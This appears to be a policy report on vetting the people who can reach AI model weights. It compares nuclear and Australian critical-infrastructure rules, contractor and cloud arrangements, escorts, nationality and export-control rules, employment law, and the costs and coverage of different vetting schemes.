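The rule requires most people with unescorted access to have new criminal-record and credit checks within five years, but the limit is three years for several groups, including network administrators, armed officers and those who can grant access. People in these groups also need another psychological assessment within five years. The plant operator therefore treats network administrators much like the staff who run the reactor, even if they have never worked on one.

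Safeguards other than vetting can also protect against these people. The plant's physical-security rule, also in the eCFR, requires two alarm stations. An operator in one cannot turn off a sensor or unlock a protected door without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other. A data centre could use the same arrangement so that a single guard on a night shift can't open the weight hall and silence its alarm.

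The NRC has a lighter vetting rule for some newer plants, set out in the eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. The rule mainly reduces the depth of the checks: it requires a new criminal-record check only every ten years and leaves out the psychological assessment. It still covers nearly the same four groups, and its clause on electronic action is identical.

Another nuclear regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, covers jobs in which someone could steal nuclear material or commit sabotage by "directing or coercing" another person. Applied literally at an AI developer, this could include almost every manager, but a narrower version is useful. A landlord's maintenance supervisor who has no key to the weight hall may still be able to send a technician in to replace a particular disk. If the technician would have no reason to question the order, the supervisor should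 be vetted.

### Australia's definition of a critical worker

Australia's definition depends on how much harm would follow if something happened to a worker. Under the Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), a critical worker is someone who meets three conditions:

- They work for the organisation responsible for the infrastructure, as an employee, intern, contractor or subcontractor.
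- Their absence or compromise would stop the infrastructure from working properly, or could cause it significant damage.
- They have access to a critical component, or control and manage one.

A critical component is a part whose absence, damage or compromise would have the same effects. For both workers and components, the organisation itself judges how serious the harm would be.

An organisation subject to the rules on risk-management programmes must identify its critical workers and assess whether they are suitable for the access they have. For certain kinds of infrastructure, including data storage or processing, it can use AusCheck, the government's background-checking service. AusCheck's *About the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program (CIRMP)* explains that an organisation which doesn't use the service must still document how it will control the risk from its staff. Under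 a stricter "enhanced" programme, critical workers need either an AusCheck background check or a relevant security clearance.

Letting each organisation judge the harm makes the definition flexible, but two data centres could classify the same job differently. When the rules were still in draft, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) warned that industries might interpret them inconsistently. It asked for clearer definitions in the law and a duty to consult workers. An organisation could also save money by listing few critical components, much as a chemical site could by drawing a small restricted area.

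### Comparing the two rules at one data centre

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on its own machines in a data centre it runs. It treats the whole building as the protected area and the machine halls as vital areas. To apply the Australian definition, it lists the machines, key store, login system, door controls and cooling as critical components.

| Person | US nuclear rule | Australian definition |
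|---|---|---|
| Technician who works alone in the weight hall | Yes | Yes |
| Identity administrator who works from home | Yes | Yes |
| The only engineer who can restart the cooling | Yes | Yes, because the engineer's absence could stop the site |
| Guard who controls the doors | Yes | Yes |
| Canteen worker who enters the building unescorted | Yes | No |
| Cleaner who can enter the offices but not the halls | Yes | Probably not |
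| Reviewer who approves vetting results but can't issue passes | Yes | Probably not |
| Researcher who can copy weights remotely but can't disrupt the machines | Yes, if theft counts as harm to security | Unclear |
| Visitor who is always under escort | No | Not normally |

For people who enter the building, the nuclear rule works like a facility-wide definition, so it covers the canteen worker. The Australian definition leaves out the canteen worker, but it might also leave out the identity administrator if the developer forgot to list the login system.

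The researcher's case matters most for an AI developer. Copying a model's weights doesn't stop a data centre from working or damage anything in it. A definition based on the infrastructure's function and on damage to it might therefore, if read literally, leave out the person best placed to steal the weights. A developer that borrows the Australian wording should add theft and misuse to the harms it counts.

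The Australian test also covers people for whom vetting is not the main remedy. If the site can't run without one cooling engineer, training a second person would help when that engineer is ill, which a background check can't do. The test is still useful because an irreplaceable employee is also an attractive target for blackmail, and managers may hesitate to suspend that person when something looks wrong.

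For most data centres, a sensible compromise is to use the nuclear rule's four groups but draw the physical boundary around the machine halls and control rooms rather than the whole building. Canteen workers and office cleaners would then not need vetting, but reviewers and remote administrators still would. This works only if the internal doors can keep unvetted people out.

### Contractors and other companies' vetting

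When the developer doesn't run the data centre itself, many of the people in that table work for a landlord or a supplier. The developer can't simply add them to its own programme, so it has to rely partly on contracts.

The usual starting point is PS-7, the control on external personnel in NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems. Under PS-7, an organisation sets and documents personnel-security requirements for its outside providers, requires the providers to follow them, and monitors whether they do. Providers must also report when a worker who holds the organisation's badges, credentials or system privileges transfers or leaves, within a period the organisation chooses.

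PS-7 doesn't say how thorough the vetting should be. A developer could meet it by requiring only a criminal-record search, as long as it put that requirement in writing and checked that the provider complied. The SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote as a set of additions to the NIST catalogue, also has suppliers pass its requirements on to their subcontractors. This matters in a data centre, where the landlord may hire a maintenance company that then hires the technician.

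A useful contract would therefore settle several points:

- which of the provider's jobs need vetting, which checks apply, and who decides on a doubtful result;
- that nobody gets access before passing;
- how quickly the provider must report a departure, a change of job or a serious concern;
- that subcontractors' staff face the same checks;
- that the developer may inspect the vetting records and refuse access to an individual.

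The nuclear rule sets stricter inspection terms than most commercial contracts. An operator that uses contractors to run parts of its vetting must reserve the right to audit them and their subcontractors at any time, without notice, and to take away copies of documents. It must audit its whole programme about once every two years, and contractors about once a year if they work off site or without its daily supervision.

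A proposed rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would lengthen these intervals to two years for contractors and three for the operator's own programme. The NRC kept a shorter interval for contractors because their work is "less easily observable". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the wider proposal is meant to save reactor owners money and would leave plants more vulnerable to attack. Public comments on the proposal were due by 27 July 2026.

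A developer doesn't have to repeat every check that another employer has already made. Under eCFR section 73.56, a nuclear operator can accept all or part of another vetting programme, so a contractor who moves between plants doesn't have to start again each time. The operator must make sure that the accepted parts meet the rule, and only it can grant unescorted access to its plant.

Accepted vetting also goes out of date. If a worker's access has lapsed for no more than 30 days, the new operator needs only fresh consent, an updated personal history and proof of identity. After a longer gap, it must also look into what the worker did during it. After three years, the worker must repeat the whole initial process.

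AI developers have no common vetting standard, so if a data centre landlord says a technician is "vetted", the developer should ask which checks the technician passed, when, and whether anyone has watched for problems since. It can then do only what is missing. Developers that use the same landlord could also share the cost of auditing it, as nuclear operators may do with a shared contractor.

### What a developer can't verify when it rents computing

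A tenant in a colocation building can lock its machines in a cage, install its own cameras and see who comes to the door. A cloud customer, by contrast, rarely knows the names of the people who could reach its data, or even how many there are. They include technicians at the site, administrators elsewhere and engineers who write the software that manages the machines.

Suppose a cloud provider says that everyone with access to customers' machines has passed a background check. The developer can put that promise in the contract and ask for an independent auditor's report, but it will still be hard to tell whether the provider counted the engineers who can change its management software, or the subcontractor who covers the night shift. A large customer that rents whole buildings may be able to negotiate for better evidence, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard terms.

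The developer's estimate of its coverage should reflect this uncertainty. Suppose 40 of its own staff can reach the weights and all have passed vetting, but the provider will say only that between 60 and 160 of its workers might also have access. If the developer can't confirm that any of those workers have passed suitable checks, its verified coverage is between 20 and 40 per cent, not 100 per cent. The true figure may be much higher, but the developer has no evidence that it is.

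Confidential computing can reduce the number of people the developer must trust. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, so the company running the machine can't read it. If this works, a remote cloud administrator may no longer be able to access the weights, and the developer can take that person off its vetting list.

A developer that uses confidential computing should keep technicians and chip-vendor engineers on its vetting list, even if it removes remote administrators. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the commercial threat models for confidential-computing chips exclude physical attacks. They also noted that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are widely used for AI, rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Better protection could remove the need to vet these staff, but new hardware features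 take years to develop, and under the SL5 standard developers should approach chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

A more drastic option is for the government to own the data centres. The think tank IFP published Nevo's proposal for a national security programme, which includes highly secure AI data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies. Only vetted people who are needed to operate a site could enter it. The proposal would also have two US agencies develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and it cites the NRC as a precedent for any changes in employment law that this might require. A government owner could investigate its staff far more thoroughly than a private one. But the proposal estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the rule on who may enter them would not cover people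 who connect remotely, who would need a similar rule.

### When an escort can replace vetting

Escorting is a sound substitute for vetting when the escort can recognise a harmful act and stop it in time. This is fairly easy when investors are viewing the machines from behind a line on the floor, but much harder when an engineer is repairing one.

The nuclear physical-security rule in the eCFR requires escorts to have training for the job, a way to call for help and unescorted access to every area where they take visitors. When a visitor is there to work, the escort must also be "generally knowledgeable of the activities to be performed by the visitor". Each plant must state in its security plan how many visitors one escort may watch.

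An escort who understands the hardware can supervise a contractor more effectively than a guard who does not. When a chip vendor's engineer connects a laptop to a faulty machine and installs new firmware, the guard sees exactly what the job sheet describes. The knowledgeable escort can ask why the engineer needs that version, check that it carries the vendor's digital signature, and notice if the engineer also connects to the machine beside it. The guard may still be useful for keeping the engineer out of other rooms, but is not a substitute for vetting the engineer.

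Even an expert escort can't watch what happens after the visitor leaves, and malicious firmware might do nothing for a month. If a visitor needs to change hardware or software, the developer should either test the machine before it handles weights again or have its own staff make the change while the visitor gives instructions. If neither is practical, the developer should both vet and escort the visitor.

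Under the nuclear rule, outside workers who need frequent or extended unescorted access must pass the full vetting, and their badges show that they are not employees. Escorting them every day would be legal but would soon take more staff time than vetting them. For example, if a full investigation takes 30 hours of staff time and a technician's visits last four hours each, the developer would have spent 32 hours on escorting by the eighth visit. In a Red Zone, where most staff need an escort all day, escorting one person would take more than 30 hours within a week.

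Having an escort should not be enough to admit someone who has been refused access. If one nuclear plant has refused someone, another operator can't admit them as an escorted visitor, or let them work on its systems under supervision, until they have gone through the full vetting process. Without such a rule, a contractor who failed a check could return the next day as an escorted visitor. AI developers don't have the nuclear industry's shared database of refusals, but each can at least apply the rule to people it has refused itself.

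Whether an escort can replace a check also depends on what the check is meant to find. The NRC's 2026 proposal would let operators escort some construction workers instead of putting them in a fitness-for-duty programme, which includes drug and alcohol testing. An attentive escort might notice that a worker is drunk, but cannot see that a worker has large debts or is secretly working for a foreign government. For those risks, escorting has to prevent the harmful act itself.

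A supplier's engineer who connects from another country can also work under escort, with a knowledgeable employee watching the session and approving each command before it runs. This is safer than leaving the supplier a permanent account, but it requires an employee to be available when something fails, which is often at night. A developer should therefore vet a few of its suppliers' emergency engineers in advance, so that a cooling failure doesn't force staff to choose between admitting an unvetted engineer and letting the machines overheat.

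## Nationality, export controls and employment law

The approaches described so far select staff for vetting by what they can access. Some politicians and investors would rather select them by personal characteristics, above all citizenship. A developer could then vet only its foreign staff, or bar them from its most advanced models altogether. The US government briefly imposed the second, stricter rule on Anthropic in June 2026.

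### The case for a nationality rule

A government has powers over its own citizens that it lacks over other people. It can order them to help its spies, refuse to renew their passports and threaten relatives who still live in the country. An engineer who is loyal to his employer in California may still give in when police in his home country visit his parents.

China is the usual example, because its National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited that law when they urged the US energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to national laboratories, and they have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit access. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (IANS, 2026) reports that Energy Department data showed more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure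 shows how many opportunities there were for theft or pressure, but not how often either happened.

Governments may also find their own nationals easier to recruit, since they can appeal to patriotism or offer a good job at home. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national convicted of stealing Google's secrets, founded a company in China. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post article, quotes a former CIA officer as saying that Saudis working in Silicon Valley are celebrated at home because the Saudi government wants to develop its own technical talent.

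After the arrest at OpenAI, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, renewed the argument that the technology industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens. Infobae also reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in court papers in March that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Pentagon's dispute with the company. According to Mint, some Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

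Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has raised similar concerns about foreign nationals in general. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, she points out that a spy can learn useful information, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are, without stealing a whole model. But that applies just as much to a citizen who sells the information.

### The case against it

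A rule that vets only foreign nationals checks many people who can do little harm and misses others who can do a great deal. A developer might have 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are foreign nationals. If 60 employees can reach the weights and 25 of those are foreign, the rule would vet 375 people who cannot reach the weights and miss 35 who can.

| Rule | People vetted | Vetted people who can reach the weights | Coverage |
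|---|---|---|---|
| Vet foreign nationals | 400 | 25 | 42% |
| Vet everyone who can reach the weights | 60 | 60 | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but the nationality rule would do badly even if foreign staff were much more dangerous. If each of the 25 foreign nationals with access were five times as likely as a citizen to steal the weights, the 35 citizens with access, whom the rule would not check, would still account for 35 ÷ (35 + 5 × 25), or 22 per cent, of the risk.

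Citizens also spy for foreign governments. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who did serious damage by selling secrets to Moscow, were both born in the United States and held security clearances. A case at Twitter is closer to an AI developer's situation. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors also charged a Saudi colleague, Ali Alzabarah, who had left for Saudi Arabia. A rule that covered only foreign staff would have applied to Alzabarah but not to Abouammo.

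Citizenship is also a poor measure of how exposed someone is to foreign pressure. A naturalised American may have parents and a flat in Shanghai, while a Chinese national who left as a small child may have no relatives there who could be threatened. Questions about relatives, money and contacts abroad are a much better guide to the risk.

Requiring citizenship could exclude many talented researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the US in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a talent tracker by MacroPolo, another research group, in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Neither figure measures citizenship, since many of these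 researchers have become Americans and some Americans study abroad. A citizenship rule would therefore exclude fewer people than the figures suggest, but probably still a large part of the research staff.

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, instead called in April 2026 for a faster route to citizenship for foreign recruits, whom she described as a national strategic asset, according to Infobae. She said that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American. OpenAI has an obvious interest in hiring foreign researchers, but those it turns away may go to work for a foreign competitor.

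The same article notes that arrests and convictions are fairly rare compared with the number of foreign workers at US technology companies. That is only weak reassurance, because the figures leave out spies who haven't been caught. The evidence of foreign pressure and recruitment supports asking everyone with significant access, including citizens, about foreign ties, and taking the answers seriously.

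### How the deemed-export rule works

US export law may require even a developer that rejects a nationality rule to treat some foreign staff differently. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of civilian goods, software and know-how that could also have military uses. They treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export because it counts as an export even if nothing crosses a border.

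A developer can work through the rule in six steps:

1. Identify the technology. The rule covers technology and source code that the regulations control. It doesn't cover published research.
2. Decide whether there would be a release. Letting someone read controlled code is a release, and so is explaining it to them in a meeting.
3. Check the person's status. US citizens, permanent residents (people with green cards), refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons under the regulations. An engineer on a work visa is.
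4. Identify the person's country, which is normally the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.
5. Find out whether exporting that technology to that country requires a licence. Exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries, but Just Security says no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.
6. If a licence is necessary, apply for it and keep the person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up somewhere else.

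Three engineers who do the same job and could do the same damage may have different access to the same controlled file. A Dutch engineer on a work visa may qualify for an exception. A Chinese engineer on a work visa has to wait for a licence, but a Chinese engineer with a green card can read the file at once.

The rule therefore can't replace vetting. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, was a permanent resident, so the rule would not have treated him as a foreign person.

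AI also makes the first step harder. In most industries a company can list its controlled files, but a model can produce controlled information that nobody has written down. An engineer who tests whether an unreleased model can explain how to make a nerve agent may receive such information. Some answers could fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a stricter set of rules for weapons, under which the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

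### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to two whole models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In a letter, he told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. This account comes from *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order explicitly covered deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

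The order was apparently prompted by concern about misuse of the models, not about staff. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, summarises a Reuters report that the government feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

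Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for all its customers. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them. A foreign researcher could therefore lose access to a model they had helped to build, regardless of their job, record or any vetting they had passed, however thorough.

The government reversed the order in two stages. On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), names only Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from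 the first letter to the last.

The withdrawal settled the matter only for those two models. The Commerce Department can also act very quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Before the letter, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at all US developers from the most advanced models, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in early June.

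A developer should therefore know in advance which employees a similar order would affect and which jobs would have nobody left to do them. If every engineer who can repair a model's safeguards at night is on a work visa, an order meant to improve security could leave nobody to make those repairs. The developer should keep this list separate from its vetting list and show it to very few people, because managers could misuse it when deciding promotions.

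### Confining the restriction to particular roles

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have handled deemed exports for decades with technology control plans, which set out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

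Under the plan, the company first works out which roles involve controlled technology, rather than starting with staff nationality. It then checks the export status of the people in those roles and, where necessary, applies for licences or changes the work. Other staff can carry on as before.

For example, a developer with 400 foreign employees might find that only its 30-person weapons-testing team is likely to see controlled information. If four members of that team need licences, the developer can move them to other tests while they wait, instead of restricting all 400 foreign employees. Just Security likewise recommends keeping people who could never get a licence out of tests designed to produce weapons information, but not away from models generally.

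The plan also needs more than a record of which files employees open, since a model may generate controlled information on request. Just Security suggests logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. These logs can deter misuse and help the company report a violation. They also contain sensitive material, so the people who can read them should also be vetted.

An export licence makes it legal to release certain technology to a person, while vetting is how the company judges whether to trust them with it. A French engineer with a licence and an American who doesn't need one both need vetting before taking custody of model weights.

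Even a good plan can confine a restriction to a few roles only when the government restricts particular technology and not every use of a model. The June letter controlled the models themselves, so it would have covered all 400 foreign employees if they used those models.

### Discrimination law in the United States

A developer that restricts staff by nationality more than export law requires may break employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin, which covers where a person or their ancestors came from. This ban applies to pay, assignments and promotion as well as hiring. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss people. That rule protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on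 work visas.

Employers in California face another legal risk under a federal civil-rights law from 1866. The federal appeals court that covers the state has applied the law to discrimination against noncitizens, and in a 2024 case against Meta it held that the law also protects US citizens from being passed over for visa holders.

Both of the main laws have security exceptions, but these are narrower than many managers may expect:

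- Under Title VII, an employer may refuse someone who has not met a national-security requirement for the job, if the requirement comes from a programme under a statute or executive order.
- Under the immigration law, an employer may prefer citizens when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

If a developer's own vetting programme allows only citizens to work on a new model, the company can't defend that rule simply by calling it a security measure. It would be in a much stronger position if a government contract required citizens for the job.

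| Rule a developer might adopt | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Vet everyone who can reach the weights | Lawful in principle, if the checks themselves are lawful |
| Vet only staff born in China | Probably national-origin discrimination |
| Hire only citizens as researchers | Probably unlawful, unless a law or government contract requires it |
| Keep an engineer on a visa from controlled code until a licence arrives | Lawful, if the export rules really require a licence |
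| Refuse a green-card holder because of export rules | Probably unlawful, because the rules don't require it |

Companies sometimes break the law while trying to obey export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in penalties after the Justice Department accused it of requiring permanent residents to show a foreign passport as part of its export checks. A developer can reduce this risk by checking export status separately from the right to work and by asking everyone in the affected role the same questions.

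A rule that doesn't mention nationality can still cause legal problems if it mostly affects one group. Questions about relatives and regular travel abroad will flag immigrants far more often than other staff. The developer should be able to explain why each question matters for the job, which is easier if it chooses roles for vetting by the assets they can access. It should treat a flagged answer as a reason to look further, not as grounds for automatic refusal.

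### What the law says about the checks themselves

US law also limits how a company carries out its checks. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that pays an outside firm for a background report must first tell the person in a separate written notice and get written permission. If it intends to refuse the person because of the report, it must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. Despite the law's name, these duties cover reports on a person's character and criminal record as well as their debts.

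California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters, also has its own Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that uses an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written authorisation and let them ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate" (quoted in Just Security).

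Lyons has a point, because a spy who reads a report listing their suspicious contacts learns which ones investigators have noticed. The foreign intelligence service can then use that to prepare its next applicant. But innocent candidates need to see their reports too, because an investigator may confuse two people with the same common name, and a candidate who never sees the mistake can't correct it.

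Just Security proposes that Congress override the relevant California procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place. That would not fully answer the objection, because federal law would still require the company to give someone a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The national-security exception in the federal law applies only to government agencies. Congress would have to override the California procedures and amend the federal law, or the government would have to do the sensitive part of the vetting.

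Other rules affect which checks a developer can run on whom. California employers must generally make a conditional job offer before they ask about convictions. The state also limits credit checks to certain kinds of work, including jobs with access to trade secrets. A developer can therefore probably check the credit of someone who has custody of its weights, but may have no legal ground to check a canteen worker's. Requiring vetting for everyone at a facility could cover both workers, but it wouldn't make the same checks lawful for both.

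### Staff in the UK and the EU

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so a rule against hiring or promoting people of a particular nationality is normally race discrimination. The act allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but the employer must be able to justify them. A company also can't put its own staff through government security vetting without an official sponsor.

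EU law bars employers from discriminating against EU citizens on grounds of nationality, and also bars discrimination by race or ethnic origin. It gives non-EU citizens less protection against different treatment based on nationality alone, though national laws may add more. The EU's data protection law lets employers handle criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to intrusive checks, because they might lose the job if they refuse, so a consent form signed in California may not make the same check lawful in France.

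US export rules can still apply to US technology once it is abroad. If a London office shows controlled US technology to an Indian engineer, this may count as a re-export to India. The office may then have to restrict the engineer's access to comply with US law and justify that decision under British law, so it needs advice on both before it assigns the work.

### Government help and proposals since October

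The US government could remove some of these difficulties by doing part of the vetting. President Trump took a step towards this on 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, when he issued a memorandum on partnerships between security agencies and willing AI companies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

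The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships, but it doesn't require any of the partnerships to include vetting. It also doesn't specify which staff an agency would check, how deeply, or what a company would learn about the result. It creates no legal right to help, and any help depends on Congress having provided the money. Agencies don't have to publish the partnerships, so a lack of announcements doesn't show that they missed the deadline.

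The memorandum also doesn't mention changing employment law. If an agency only advised a company to refuse someone, the company might have to defend that decision in court without knowing the agency's reasons. A formal security requirement under a statute or executive order would protect the company better.

Congress was considering insider threats at AI companies before the arrest at OpenAI became public. On 29 September Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They would also have to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that had. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes the main duties:

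- Report their policies on vetting, access controls and the protection of weights, and certify the information again at least every 90 days.
- Report known or suspected security incidents, such as espionage or theft.
- Tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that presents an acute national security risk.

The bill would require companies to disclose their vetting rules to the Pentagon, but as described it would not tell them whom to vet. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* shows that Banks is particularly worried about Chinese nationals, but the reporting duties apply to a company's policies and incidents regardless of staff nationality. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that in a letter on 7 October, Banks asked the Pentagon to find out which assets developers consider most sensitive and how they control employees'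 access.

A proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee in June, takes a similar approach. It calls for guidance on matching vetting and other safeguards to the sensitivity of a person's access. Contractors would not have to follow the guidance.

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

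The confirmed steps after the arrest were more modest, and none specified which staff a developer should vet. OpenAI said it had ended Alfozan's employment. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. Its chair, Jay Clayton, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November concerns the use of AI chips in overseas data centres, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

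## Comparing burden and coverage in a worked example

This example uses an invented developer with 5,000 employees and contractors. Of these, 120 have direct access to the weights of its best model and another 480 have indirect access, so 600 people can reach the weights. The developer also lets 1,800 people enter its restricted sites unescorted, including 450 of the 600 who can reach the weights. All the figures about the company's staff and the risk they pose are illustrative, but most of the prices and waiting times are official.

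The developer is choosing between four definitions of its vetted population:

- Option A vets the 120 people with direct access.
- Option B vets all 600 people with direct or indirect access. This is an asset-based definition.
- Option C vets the 1,800 people who may enter restricted sites unescorted. This is a facility-wide definition.
- Option D vets everyone.

For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone the developer vets passes. If V is the set of people who have passed vetting and R is the set who can reach the weights, coverage is |V ∩ R| ÷ |R|. The number of people vetted who cannot reach the weights is |V| − |V ∩ R|.

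| Option | People vetted | Vetted people who can reach the weights | Coverage | Vetted people who cannot reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 120 | 20% | 0 |
| B | 600 | 600 | 100% | 0 |
| C | 1,800 | 450 | 75% | 1,350 |
| D | 5,000 | 600 | 100% | 4,400 |

Option C requires vetting three times as many people as option B but misses 150 remote workers who can reach the weights. Adding them to option C would cover everyone with access, but the developer would first have to identify them. Avoiding that work is one of the main reasons for choosing a facility-wide definition.

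Option B has 100 per cent coverage only because the calculation assumes that its list of 600 names includes everyone who can reach the weights. If the trace missed 100 people, half of whom are allowed to enter restricted sites, the true number with access is 700. Coverage then falls to 86 per cent under option B and 71 per cent under option C, but stays at 100 per cent under option D.

Option B still does better than option C unless the trace missed more than 150 people who may enter the restricted sites. That would be a large error, at least a fifth of the people with access, but a developer that has never traced indirect access might well make it.

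### What the checks cost

The cost of the checks is the number of deep checks times their unit price, plus the number of basic checks times theirs. The first column of figures below uses round prices of $5,000 for a deep check and $100 for a basic one. The second uses official US prices.

| Definition | Round prices | Official US prices |
|---|---|---|
| A, all deep checks | $0.60 million | $0.71 million |
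| B, all deep checks | $3.00 million | $3.53 million |
| C, all deep checks | $9.00 million | $10.60 million |
| D, all deep checks | $25.00 million | $29.45 million |
| D, deep checks for the 600 and basic checks for the other 4,400 | $3.44 million | $4.40 million |

The official prices come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95 per cent of US federal background investigations. For the year from October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, used for Top Secret clearances, and $197 for a Tier 1 investigation, its most basic. DCSA sells these investigations to government agencies, so an AI developer can't order 600 directly. The prices are still a useful guide to what a thorough investigation costs an organisation that does many of them.

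The $5,890 doesn't include judging the results. Defence agencies pay $350 more for a Tier 5 investigation that comes with a decision. DCSA also adds $990 when it has to make enquiries abroad, which could happen often at a company with many foreign-born staff. If half of the 600 needed this, option B would cost $297,000 more.

Adding basic checks for everybody else to option B costs only about $0.87 million more. These checks would give the developer some protection if its trace had missed people, since someone would at least have confirmed their identity and searched for a criminal record. But an administrator the trace missed would have had only a basic check, which falls short of the standard their access requires.

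Prices in other countries vary widely, mainly because the checks differ. AGSVA, the Australian government's vetting agency, charged A$884 for its lowest clearance and A$15,280 for its highest in 2023–24. At those prices, the highest clearance for the 600 would cost about A$9.2 million. Giving the other 4,400 the lowest would add A$3.9 million, so basic checks for everyone are not always cheap.

British prices are much lower. The aviation industry pays £150 for a Security Check, according to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, 2026). A basic criminal-record check from the government's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) has cost £20 since October 2026. At these prices, the two-level version of option D would cost about £178,000. But a Security Check relies mainly on records and is not equivalent to a Tier 5 investigation, which includes interviews.

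Continuing checks add little to the price. DCSA charges $83.40 a year to keep one person in its continuous vetting system, or about $50,000 for the 600 people in option B. A private developer would probably pay more for less thorough checks, because it can't search the same government databases. It would also need staff to look into the alerts.

### What waiting costs

Official checks can take most of a year. The table combines the prices above with recent waiting times from AGSVA (2026) and from ClearanceJobs, a trade site that reported DCSA's figures for private-industry applicants.

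| Check | Price | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret (Tier 5) | $5,890 | 243 days on average |
| US Secret (Tier 3) | $455 | 197 days on average |
| Australia's highest clearance | A$15,280 | 184 working days (median) |
| Australia's lowest clearance | A$884 | 21 working days (median) |

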